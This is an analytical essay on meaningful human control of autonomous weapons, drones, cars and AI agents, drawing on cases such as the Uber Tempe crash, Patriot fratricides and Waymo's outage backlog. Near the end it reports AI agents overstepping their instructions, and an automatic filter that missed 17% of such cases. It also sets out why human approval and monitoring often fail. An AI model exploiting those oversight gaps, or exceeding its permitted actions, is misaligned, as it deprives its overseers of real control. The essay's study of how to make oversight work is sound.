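| Distal and proximal control | Does the list of people who shape a flight include the regulator and the designers as well as the pilot? |
| Tracing | Does each person in the chain of control have the knowledge and ability for their part? |
| Tracking | Does the drone change its behaviour when the relevant reasons change, and can people challenge what it does? |
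| Integrated system | Has anyone tested the drone, radio link, pilot's display and launch site together? |
| Design and evaluation | Does the company apply the same requirements to flight records as it did to the design? |
| Updating | After a near miss, who changes the software, and who retrains the pilots? |
| Broad involvement | Did the clinic and the people under the route help set the requirements? |
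| Joint control | Is it clear at every moment whether the pilot or the software is flying? |
| Redundancy | If the pilot can't respond, who or what takes her place? |

Redundancy is Calvert's own addition to the theory. It matters most when people depend on the system.

Calvert drew these principles from published work on defence, driving and healthcare, and from related ideas about design and accountability. They carefully summarise what writers think matters, but they are not evidence of what prevents accidents. He concedes that tracking is harder to capture in his framework than tracing. A company can list the responsible people in an afternoon, but it may need years of testing to show that a drone responds to the right reasons.

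### The argument for requiring human control

These accounts explain what human control involves, but not why anyone should insist on it. The main argument has three premises:

1. When a decision endangers people, someone must be answerable for it.
2. Nobody can properly answer for a decision without having had control over it.
3. Machines cannot answer for decisions.

It follows that a person must have control over decisions that endanger people. Critics have challenged every premise.

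#### Whether someone must be answerable

People at risk might care more about staying alive than about having someone to blame. Suppose human operators kill ten bystanders a year, and a machine working alone would kill two. Insisting on human operators so that someone is answerable would mean eight more deaths a year, while a public fund could compensate the families of the machine's two victims without anyone being found at fault. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines without fear or anger might obey the laws of war better than soldiers, although he did not assume that anyone would succeed in building them.

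Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that compensation can't replace criminal responsibility, because paying for the damage doesn't condemn a war crime. They also argue that a machine that performs better on average can still make mistakes that a person would easily catch. In tests designed to fool them, image-recognition systems have mistaken school buses for ostriches. A person working with the machine might prevent one of the two remaining deaths, and someone who will have to answer for a death has a reason to try. The objection is stronger for accidents that nobody could have foreseen, where compensation may be the only possible remedy.

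#### Whether answering requires control

People often answer for things they didn't control. A dog's owner may have to pay for a bite she couldn't have prevented. The philosopher Susanne Burri argues that the worry about responsibility goes away if commanders deploy autonomous weapons only where they can identify conditions that make the attack permissible. A commander who deploys one elsewhere is responsible for the harm.

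But the dog's owner only has to pay. She isn't convicted of assault, because criminal guilt usually requires knowledge, intention and the capacity to have acted otherwise. Burri's commander controls the decision to deploy, so the example changes when control is exercised but doesn't show that control is unnecessary.

Early control works only if the commander can predict well enough what the weapon will do. Amoroso and Tamburrini give the example of the Harpy NG, an Israeli weapon that can circle for up to nine hours looking for enemy radars to destroy. A radar may be in open country at launch, but the enemy may have moved it next to a hospital by the sixth hour. The commander could then plausibly say she hadn't known about the move. If a court blamed her for letting the weapon search for so long, that would be a good reason to limit search times in future.

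#### Whether machines can answer

Courts fine companies even though companies aren't human. A future machine might explain its decision, admit a mistake and change its behaviour, which is much of what we ask of people.

But a company answers for its actions through people, since its shareholders lose money and its directors can go to prison. Answering for a decision takes more than explaining it. A flight recorder can help explain a crash, but it can't be held responsible for one. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues treat responsibility as something only humans have. That is a safe assumption for a drone, which has nothing to lose, but it would need a fuller argument for a machine with interests of its own.

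#### How much the argument supports

Even if all three premises are true, they don't require a person to approve every action, because someone could satisfy them by setting good limits a year earlier.

An argument from human dignity would require more. The philosopher Robert Sparrow holds that when an autonomous weapon attacks, in a sense nobody decides whether the target should live or die, and that this is profoundly disrespectful to the target. Burri disagrees, comparing the weapon to a lion, which doesn't disrespect its prey by hunting it. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that deciding to kill should involve weighing the value of a life as well as checking that the target is legitimate. Their reply is persuasive for weapons aimed at people, but it has little bearing on a delivery drone, which isn't meant to kill anyone.

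### Three test cases

#### Seconds to approve each recommendation

Suppose an operator must approve every target that a program recommends. The program sends her 120 an hour, which gives her 30 seconds for each, but a proper check takes four minutes. She can check 15 an hour and has to approve or reject the other 105 without a proper check.

The operator is in the loop, but for most targets she is much like the person Roff and Moyes describe, who presses "fire" when prompted. She also lacks the ability that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues require. More time might not be enough if she is prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

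The tracing condition handles this case less well. The operator may know the program's weaknesses and know that others will blame her, so she has the required understanding, but she still can't prevent a mistake. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that tracing needs people who can prevent bad outcomes, though their formal definition mentions only understanding. Tracing is more useful for finding out who set the pace. If her commander knew that a check took four minutes and demanded 120 decisions an hour anyway, he should answer for the unchecked targets. He could fix the problem by slowing the program down or by having it discard any target she hasn't had time to check.

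#### A landmine

Amoroso and Tamburrini note that a landmine, though far simpler than most autonomous systems, arguably fits the US definition of an autonomous weapon because it "selects" and attacks a target without further human action. It is also highly predictable, since it explodes when someone steps on it.

A landmine usually fails the tracking condition because it doesn't track the reasons of the soldier who buried it. The soldier usually wants to stop enemy troops, but the mine responds to weight and would also kill a farmer. If he wants to kill anyone who comes that way, the mine does track his reasons, and he is guilty of an indiscriminate attack. Even then, it stops tracking them if he changes his mind or the war ends.

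When a soldier buries a mine, it may pass the tracing condition, because he knows what it does and that others will hold him responsible. Forty years later, he may be dead and the map of the minefield lost. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition sets no time limit, so a strict reader could say the mine still passes. Roff and Moyes handle this case better, because they require a person to start the process while her information is still relevant. A mine that disarmed itself after a month would be easier to defend, though it could still kill a farmer during that month.

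#### A fighter that takes over from its pilot

In 2014 the US Air Force began fitting its F-16 fighters with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. The system compares the jet's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. Just before a crash becomes unavoidable, it takes control, rolls the jet upright and pulls it into a climb, then hands control back. In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a hard turn, and his jet dived towards the ground. The system pulled the jet out of the dive, and he regained consciousness and flew home.

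The pilot controlled nothing while he was unconscious, but the system still meets both conditions for meaningful control. It tracked his reasons, since he wanted to live, and its behaviour traces back to engineers and officers who understood it. He therefore had more meaningful control of his jet than the operator has over most of the targets she approves.

Toshiyuki Inagaki, a Japanese engineer, has studied when a machine should have the authority to act without a person's consent. One of his examples is an engine failure during take-off, when the pilot has to decide whether to stop before the plane is going too fast to stop on the runway. He found that neither the pilot nor the automation should always have the final say. The pilot's judgement is valuable if she has time to use it, but close to the critical speed even a short hesitation could be disastrous. Inagaki and his colleagues also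 proposed a level between 6 and 7 on the Sheridan and Verplank scale, at which the computer tells the person what it is about to do, so that they aren't taken by surprise, and then does it at once without waiting for a veto.

A machine should sometimes override a person, but only with good evidence that the person can't or won't act in time. A pilot may fly dangerously low on purpose to hide from a missile. The designers of the F-16's crash-avoidance system therefore made avoiding a crash only their third priority, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way. The system waits until the last moment to act, and a conscious pilot can override it with a switch on the control stick.

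On Boeing's 737 MAX, software called MCAS could override the pilots and push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading of the plane's angle, even if that reading was wrong. Faulty readings triggered it on two flights, in 2018 and 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the first crew were trying to counter software they hadn't been told about.

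### Rival accounts

#### Different levels for different weapons

Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that human control over weapons must always serve three purposes: catching the weapon's mistakes, keeping someone criminally responsible, and ensuring that a moral agent makes decisions about people's lives. How much control this takes depends on what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works, so they reject a single standard for all weapons and instead adapt five levels of human control from the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

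| Level | Who does what | When they would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| 2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses | By default |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve it | By agreed exception, such as for targets planned in advance or in places without civilians |
| 4 | A program selects and attacks, and a person can abort | By agreed exception, only for defence against objects such as missiles |
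| 5 | A program selects and attacks alone | Never, unless limits on time and place are so tight that the choice is really the operator's |

Britain's Brimstone missile is a borderline case. It can search for targets by itself within a box that an operator draws on the map. Amoroso and Tamburrini consider this too much autonomy, and the Royal Air Force seems to have had similar doubts about using the autonomous mode in Afghanistan. It didn't fit the rules of engagement there, so the air force had the missile modified so a person could pick the target with a laser.

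This approach deals with the F-16 and the landmine more sensibly than a uniform rule would, but the level alone doesn't show whether control is meaningful, since even the operator with only 30 seconds per target is at level 3. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore also require that systems explain their recommendations and that operators be trained to know where those systems fail.

#### Control by an organisation

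Merel Ekelhof, a researcher on military technology, argues that writers focus too much on the person nearest the weapon. Calvert reports her view that armed forces distribute control across many people, so human control needn't involve a direct link to the weapon. A pilot who sees only cloud may release a bomb on coordinates that analysts found, lawyers reviewed and a commander approved. It would be strange to say that nobody controlled the attack.

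Ekelhof's view describes large organisations well, but each person in one may rely on someone else's check, as the drone's engineers and pilots did with the overhead wires. She recognises this risk, and says that trusting a process isn't the same as exercising meaningful control. An organisation still needs someone who understands how the checks work together.

#### Command instead of control

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, want to replace "control". They argue that it implies micromanagement, which is slow and depends on radio links that an enemy can jam. They want commanders to treat machines somewhat like junior officers, stating the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, then leaving the method to the machine. They also deny that autonomous weapons create a gap in responsibility, on the grounds that a chain of human decisions always leads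 to the weapons' use.

In a fictional example, a driverless vehicle carries an unconscious soldier to surgery. The commander chooses a partly hidden route and tells the vehicle to notify her, with a recommendation, if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree then forces a detour that would add 7%. The vehicle tries to report this, but it has lost its radio link, so it takes the detour anyway. The commander gets the message partway through the detour and approves.

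On a 40-minute journey, the vehicle would exceed its limit by 48 seconds, and waiting for a reply might have killed a man who depended on the vehicle. But the commander's approval came too late to count as authorisation. She should have said beforehand what the vehicle could do if it lost contact. She would then also have met the tracing condition, provided she understood the vehicle. Hepworth and colleagues define meaningful human control as direct oversight with a chance to intervene, which is much narrower than Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account. The two sides therefore disagree less than the new name suggests.

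Their claim about responsibility is weaker. The engineers and pilots who misunderstood the landing sensor also made a chain of human decisions, but none of them understood both the danger and their own responsibility. The example is also an easy case because the vehicle is being used to save a life. It would be much harder to excuse a weapon that exceeded its limits by 2% while being used to kill someone.

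#### Whether strict versions amount to a ban

Requiring a person to choose every target would rule out some weapons that few people object to. Israel's Iron Dome and the US Phalanx system shoot down incoming rockets, shells or missiles, sometimes with too little time for anyone to approve each shot. Amoroso and Tamburrini cite both systems as reasons to reject the strictest requirements for human control.

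Critics are right that a strict requirement for meaningful human control would work as a ban, and some supporters would agree. Human Rights Watch, in a passage quoted by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, treats a ban on fully autonomous weapons as equivalent to requiring such control. This counts against the requirement only if it would forbid weapons that people have good reason to keep. They probably have good reason to keep Iron Dome, but no good reason to keep a machine that hunts people through a city without supervision.

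Amoroso and Tamburrini's exceptions would allow defensive systems like these, but only once states had agreed on each exception. If agreement had to be unanimous, a single government could block an exception for a rival's missile defences, which would then be banned by default.

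## Whether people can use the authority they are given

A pilot supervising ten drones may have the authority to take over any of them, but that is little use if an alarm gives her only four seconds before one hits a crane. She has to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act before the drone can respond. Psychologists, regulators and accident investigators have learned a lot about how long these steps take and where they go wrong.

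### The time condition

An intervention works only if all its steps fit into the time before the harm occurs:

t(notice) + t(understand) + t(decide) + t(act) + t(take effect) < t(harm)

The clock for t(harm) starts when the person could first notice the danger, which may be long after the machine detected it. For the pilot, plausible figures might be:

| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Notice the alarm | 0.5 |
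| Work out which drone it is and what is ahead | 3 |
| Choose a way round | 1 |
| Press the control | 0.5 |
| The command reaches the drone and the drone changes course | 2 |
| Total | 7 |

At 25 metres per second, the drone covers 175 metres in seven seconds, so an alarm at 100 metres comes too late. The company could fit a sensor with a longer range, let the drone stop by itself, or halve the drone's speed, which would give the pilot eight seconds from the same alarm.

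Seven seconds is also too short a limit if it is only her average, because she would then be late about half the time. A company needs to allow for how long its slower pilots take on a bad day. *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems* (Ríos Insua, Caballero and Naveiro, 2021) builds a similar margin into a model of when a car should hand control to its driver. In the model, the car must plan far enough ahead to cover the driver's reaction time plus a safety buffer, and the paper gives five seconds as a typical planning period.

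The steps can overlap, since a driver may reach for the wheel while still working out what is wrong. She may also skip the second step, which makes her faster but more likely to do the wrong thing.

### How quickly drivers take over

Researchers have measured takeover most often in cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It defined takeover time as the interval between a warning or critical event and the driver's first intervention, such as braking or steering. The 520 average times reported for different conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds.

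Much of that range comes from how urgent the situation was. The slowest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, and they had no reason to hurry. Comparisons within the same study are more informative:

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 s slower |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s faster |
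| Sound or vibration instead of a purely visual request | 1.41 s faster |
| Any takeover request instead of none | 0.58 s faster |

The results for closed eyes and for the type of request come from five studies or fewer. Another meta-analysis, *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time*, covers 51 studies and attributes a much larger reduction of 64.7% to takeover alerts. Both analyses suggest that drivers respond faster to an alert, but an engineer shouldn't rely on either figure for a particular car.

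These averages probably understate how long drivers take to respond. Nearly all the studies used simulators, and most tested the same people repeatedly, so many participants had just practised. The averages also left out drivers who never responded. Zhang and colleagues warn that crashes may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and that their results can't show how much time would be safe.

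#### The ten-second rule

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out what a car must do when its driver needs to take back control. It covers automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h, on roads that prohibit pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic.

When the car reaches a situation it can't handle, it issues a transition demand, which is a request for the driver to take over. It keeps driving while it waits and must escalate the warning within four seconds. If the driver still hasn't responded, the car starts a minimum risk manoeuvre to stop, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the demand began. After a severe failure, it may start the manoeuvre immediately.

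At 130 km/h, a car that held its speed would cover 361 metres in those ten seconds. It would travel another 163 metres while braking at 4 m/s², the most the regulation normally allows in this manoeuvre. A car with an unresponsive driver could therefore travel more than half a kilometre before stopping.

The regulation protects people mainly by requiring the car to cope if the driver does nothing. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or steer without waiting for the driver. Before a foreseeable event, such as a motorway exit, it must request a takeover early enough to stop beforehand if the driver doesn't respond. The rule does not establish that drivers can safely regain control in ten seconds.

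The car must also check that the driver is available. It issues a transition demand if she unbuckles her belt or leaves her seat for more than a second. Otherwise it looks for at least two signs of availability in the past 30 seconds, such as blinking or head movements. If it can't find them, it warns her, and after 15 seconds of warning it issues a transition demand. It switches off any film on its own display when it issues the demand, but it can't stop her from using her phone.

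### Control without understanding

A driver who has put her hands back on the wheel may not yet know what is around her. In a simulator experiment published in 2014, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after the automation switched off, more than ten times the average takeover time. Zhang and colleagues also point to experiments in which drivers under pressure took over fast but braked or steered dangerously. If a car company reports only how soon drivers touched the controls, it measures the fourth step of the time condition and may miss a failure in the second.

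People are also poor judges of their own control. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, tested 24 drivers in a virtual-reality simulator. The drivers steered along a country road at a fixed 50 km/h, repeatedly overtaking slower traffic. In each of eight automated trials, the automation failed without warning and steered towards a motorcyclist, and the driver had to correct the steering to avoid a crash.

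In four of each driver's eight trials, the driver and the automation steered together, and each could sense the other's force through the wheel. In the other four, the automation steered until the driver pushed hard enough to take full control. Drivers reacted faster and kept more time between themselves and a collision when they shared the steering. They also tended to feel more in control, although that comparison was exploratory.

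Surprisingly, slower reactions went with a stronger feeling of control. Complacency could explain this, but not why shared steering produced both faster reactions and higher ratings than the other arrangement. George and colleagues suggest that drivers who react late have to make bigger corrections, which may make them feel they are doing more. The result could also be due to chance, because they tested 15 predicted links between behaviour and ratings, and this one would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for that many tests.

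Drivers also felt that the car "understood" them when it resisted their steering less, even though it was following a recorded path and couldn't respond to their intentions. A manufacturer could therefore make drivers feel in control by reducing this resistance, without giving them any more control.

The experiment was small. Its participants were 23 to 36 years old, came from a university community and knew that the automation might fail. George and colleagues present the experiment as a test of their method, and say that feeling in control doesn't prove that a system meets the conditions for meaningful human control. An ordinary driver with a year of uneventful commuting would probably be less ready than these participants.

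### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The automation was driving, and one operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds in its 2019 report:

| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | The radar detects Herzberg, and the software classes her as a vehicle |
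| 5.2 s onwards | The software switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", discarding her earlier movements each time |
| 1.2 s | The software recognises that a collision is imminent but holds back from braking for one second |
| 0.2 s | An alarm sounds and the car begins to slow |
| 0.02 s | The operator takes the wheel |

The operator had been looking down at her phone for much of the trip, and looked up only about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and named her distraction as the probable cause.

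Uber had also made her task much harder than necessary. Its engineers added the one-second delay because the software often braked for false alarms, and they counted on the operator to step in when a hazard was real. But the alarm didn't sound until the delay was over, which left her 0.2 seconds, less than a third of the fastest average in Zhang and colleagues' data. If the car had braked hard at 7 m/s² instead of waiting, it would have slowed to roughly 17 mph by the time it reached Herzberg.

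Uber had turned off Volvo's emergency braking while its own software was driving, and had cut the crew from two operators to one a few months earlier. It filmed its operators but rarely checked the recordings. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment, poor supervision and failure to deal with complacency as contributing factors. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

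She deserved some of the blame, because she could have watched the road. But it was predictable that a person sitting alone at night in a car that rarely needed her would stop watching. A company that relies on someone in that position has to check that she is still watching.

### The Patriot shootings

The Patriot is an American missile system that can shoot down aircraft and incoming missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. They destroyed a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on 23 March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy Hornet on 2 April, killing its pilot.

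In the first case, the Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as a missile aimed at the battery. The crew checked for the electronic signal that identifies friendly aircraft but received none, probably because the Tornado's equipment was broken. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

The crew had a minute, far longer than the drone pilot's four seconds, and that was ample time to press the button or leave it alone. But they couldn't get the information they needed to understand what they were seeing. The British inquiry found that the battery had no proper communications link to others who might have recognised the plane. The crew had trained to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms.

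That trust made little sense given the traffic overhead. According to the US Defense Science Board's 2005 review, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the software misclassified just one friendly flight in a thousand as a missile, it would raise 41 false alarms for nine real ones. A crew that believed every alarm would then be wrong more than four times out of five, even though the software was 99.9% accurate on friendly aircraft.

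In the second case, the crew did not intend to fire. Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer ordered the launchers brought to "ready" in response to what looked like a missile. The battery was in automatic mode, so making the launchers ready allowed it to fire. The officer had authority over the weapon but misunderstood what his order would do.

### Reviewing a machine's recommendations

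People who check recommendations at a desk usually have more time than a driver or a missile crew, but they still miss many errors, partly because of automation bias.

In a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), about 1,400 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some used a system that discriminated and others used one designed to be fair. Participants were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. With the fair system, their choices were less biased by gender but still reflected their own prejudices. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the system.

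The decisions were made in an experiment, and a loan officer might take more care with a real applicant. But even a careful officer sees one case at a time, and discrimination may be visible only across many. Suppose a program recommends 60 of every 100 men and 40 of every 100 equally qualified women. Each woman it rejects will have some weakness in her application that seems to explain the result. Someone who analyses a few thousand decisions together is much more likely to find the discrimination.

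Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programming, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approve 93% of these requests. The company's paper *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Many of them seem to have moved from approving each action to supervising the agent and stepping in when needed.

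A 93% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If 20 of every 1,000 requests would do damage, a user who refuses 70 could have stopped all 20 or none. To tell which, Anthropic would need to know how many harmful requests users approved. The figures also come from Anthropic, which sells the agent, and they describe people who chose to use it, mostly for programming.

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), compared the requirements of 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms with research on how people behave, and concluded that people mostly can't meet them. He also argues that such policies can make matters worse, since an agency may adopt a faulty algorithm on the grounds that a human will catch its mistakes. Green did not measure what happened in the agencies themselves, so some may do better than he fears.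 The Joint Research Centre's later results fit his argument well.

### Too many requests at once

Even a careful reviewer can't help if she is busy with someone else's problem. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, affecting roughly 130,000 residents, according to Reuters' *Waymo to update software after San Francisco power outage snarls self-driving vehicles* (2025). Traffic lights went dark, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road.

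Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) describes a team of "fleet response" agents who answer these requests. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the San Francisco power outage, but sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed. The delays added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended its service in the area.

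SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that over 1,500 of the taxis stalled and that people had to retrieve vehicles by hand at least 63 times. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and stopped cars obstructed firefighters at two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to say how many remote operators it has for each car.

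A hypothetical example shows how quickly such a system can fail. Suppose a company runs 800 cars, each sending one request an hour that takes a minute to answer. That makes 800 minutes of work an hour, enough to keep about 13 staff busy. With 14 staff, cars would wait more than a minute on average, because requests arrive at random and sometimes bunch together. With 20 staff, the average wait would be under a second.

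Then the power fails, and each car needs help ten times as often, or after every six minutes of driving. Answering every request promptly would keep about 133 staff busy, but the 20 on duty can answer only 1,200 requests an hour. A waiting car can't send another request, so the queue eventually stops growing. At that point, only about 120 cars are driving at any moment, 20 are getting an answer, and the other 660 are waiting in the road, for an average of 33 minutes each.

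The time condition fails because each car has to wait for a free person before anyone can even notice its problem, although the staff are as fast and careful as before. The same cause also makes requests from every car ten times as frequent, so a company that planned for each car's average would badly underestimate the staff it needed.

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when it was first deploying its cars, and that they had worked in smaller outages. It has since begun giving cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This is probably better than keeping a hundred extra people on standby, but it means a car will sometimes cross a dark junction without a person's confirmation, because engineers decided beforehand that it could.

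### Remedies that have evidence

Training helps most when people experience the machine failing. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 engineering students run a simulated life-support plant with a computer that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the computer give wrong advice during training checked its later advice more thoroughly than those who had only heard that it could fail. But some still followed wrong advice. Second takeovers were also faster in Zhang and colleagues' data, which suggests that practice helps, although the data don't show how long the benefit lasts.

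Supervisors can plant false alarms or errors, known as seeded test cases, to counter people's tendency to miss what they rarely see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in images resembling X-rays of luggage. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Airports therefore insert pictures of fake weapons into real X-ray images and tell the screener afterwards. In later experiments by Wolfe's group, short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, reduced the misses.

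Planted cases also measure whether oversight works. A company could mix 50 harmful requests, contained so that they can't do damage, with an AI agent's real ones. If the user refuses 30 of the planted requests, the company knows she catches about 60%. That would be far more informative than her approval rate.

Good evidence also supports asking people to make fewer decisions. Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied 112 doctors and other clinicians who received computer reminders about patients' care. With each additional reminder during a visit, the clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept one. The study was observational, so sicker patients, who prompt more reminders, may explain part of the effect. Anthropic reduced Claude Code's permission requests by 84% in internal use by confining the agent to a sandbox, a closed area where its mistakes can do little damage. The user then has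 to decide mainly when the agent tries to reach outside the sandbox.

Asking people to make fewer decisions is an improvement only if the right decisions are left to them. Anthropic has built an automatic filter that approves an agent's routine actions and blocks dangerous ones. In the company's test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. A user who relies on such a filter is no longer asked about the actions it wrongly approves.

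Experiments as well as arithmetic support limits on workload. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found that people monitoring an automated system caught its failures easily when they had nothing else to do, but missed many when they had two other tasks. US rules limit technicians who screen cervical smears by eye to 100 slides a day. Nobody has established the right limit for drones per pilot or approvals per hour, so a company would have to find its own by testing. It should then make the machine slow down or stop sending work when staff reach that limit, at least where waiting is safe.

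### Remedies that only sound plausible

Uber went back to two operators after the Tempe crash, but adding a second person may not prevent more errors. Skitka and colleagues (2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone in a flight simulation and found that the crews were just as likely to miss events that the automation failed to report, and to follow its wrong instructions. Each member may assume that the other is checking. A second person might still help if she has a separate task, such as watching the operator's eyes, or if she makes her own decision before she sees the operator's.

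Explanations have a similar weakness. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that people were more likely to accept an AI system's recommendations when it explained them, whether or not the recommendations were correct. Making people think first may work better. In an experiment with 199 participants, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had some participants either commit to an answer before seeing the AI's or wait for the AI's answer to appear. These participants relied on wrong advice less than those who only received an explanation, but they liked these designs least. A company that chooses its interface by user preference may therefore pick one that makes users worse at catching mistakes.

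Telling people that they are responsible is the easiest remedy and probably the most common. The drivers in George and colleagues' experiment felt responsible under both steering arrangements, yet they reacted more slowly under one of them. Feeling responsible can give people a reason to pay attention, but it can't give a pilot three more seconds or help a Patriot crew identify whose plane is on the screen.

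Green would require a government agency to show, before it uses an algorithm, evidence that its staff can oversee it in the way the agency proposes, and the public would be able to review that evidence. Agencies may not be able to run an experiment with 1,400 people for every new program, but they could start with a much smaller test, such as 50 planted errors and a normal week's workload. If the staff missed most of the errors, the agency would know not to count on human review to make the program safe.

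## Authority over decisions fixed before the system runs

When a pilot has too little time to intervene, her drone's behavior depends mostly on choices other people made months earlier. These prior decisions are made in design, training or mission planning, and the system later applies them without further human input.

| What people settle early | Example |
|---|---|
| Training data | The photographs from which a drone's software learns to recognise people |
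| Thresholds | How sure the software must be that a garden is empty before the drone lands |
| Target descriptions | The shapes or radio signals that a weapon searches for |
| Permitted areas | The corridor over the town, or the valley a weapon may search |
| Fallback behaviour | What the drone does when its radio link fails |

Some decisions made before a system runs don't look like decisions about safety. An engineer who trains a drone only on daytime photographs, because they are easier to find, makes it worse at noticing people at night. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) warns that AI systems amplify biases from their training data and their designers. For example, if nearly all the fighters in a weapon's training images are men, its software may treat being a man as a sign of being a fighter, although nobody wrote that rule.

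### One threshold through three stages

Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* divides control over a weapon into three stages: engineers design it, commanders decide whether and where to use it, and operators guide it, watch it and end its attacks.

Suppose engineers design a weapon that searches for mobile missile launchers, which resemble lorries. The software gives each vehicle a score, and the engineers let the weapon attack anything above 0.90. In tests at this threshold, it finds 80% of launchers and mistakes one lorry in 1,000 for a launcher. At a threshold of 0.97, it would find 60% of launchers and mistake one lorry in 10,000.

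A commander then chooses where to send the system. On a desert track that 20 lorries use each day, the lower threshold would produce a mistake about once in 50 days. On a motorway with 5,000 lorries a day, it would produce five mistakes a day, and even the higher threshold would produce one every two days. The engineers couldn't know which road she would choose, and she can't choose sensibly unless they tell her the error rate. Just Security argues that commanders need to understand the risks of the particular system, but don't need to write code, any more than they need to know the physics of a bullet.

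Most of the decision has been made by the time an operator sees a vehicle marked "launcher" on her screen. She could still stop the attack, but if the interface designer left out the vehicle's score, she can't tell whether it was 0.91 or 0.99. Just Security concludes that operators in some ways have the least control of anyone involved.

*Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish, describes a NATO research group's framework that also covers law and policy, testing, rehearsal and a debrief after each mission. The debrief matters for the threshold because it lets the operator tell the engineers about three lorries that the software nearly attacked. The group's final report came out on 14 January, according to GovCon Exec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* (2026).

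Boardman and McNeish accept that sometimes only prior control is possible, for instance when an enemy jams the radio or a missile arrives too fast for anyone to respond. In such cases, the framework's sample requirements would have the system give people enough information to understand the situation it is likely to meet while unsupervised. But the group left the amounts in square brackets, as in "[sufficient time]", for each project to fill in, and setting them is most of the difficulty.

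### How officials settle a rocket's destruction in advance

Autonomous flight termination, in which a unit on board a rocket destroys it if it strays, is the clearest case of a decision made before the system runs. Traditionally, a range officer on the ground watched the rocket and sent the destruct command. Mobility Engineering's *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable*, a trade article about a commercial onboard unit, says the officer may have only 2.5 seconds to interpret the data and decide. Vandenberg Space Force Base's *Flight Termination System* says companies launching from the US military's Eastern and Western Ranges had to switch to autonomous systems by 1 October 2025, for reasons of resilience, cost and capacity.

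NASA describes the software as a common core, a "wrapper" around it, and a mission data load, which contains the rules for one flight. The launch company normally drafts these rules, and officials review them.

#### Deriving the rules

The FAA's *Flight Abort Rule Development* (2021) describes one acceptable method. Engineers work out every path on which the rocket could still complete a useful mission. They then simulate failures, such as an engine nozzle that jams to one side, and calculate where the debris would fall. They draw limits that the rocket may not cross, placed so that expected casualties stay within the legal maximum. Finally, they check that destroying the rocket at each limit would reduce the risk to the public, and recalculate the remaining risk, including the chance that the destruct system fails.

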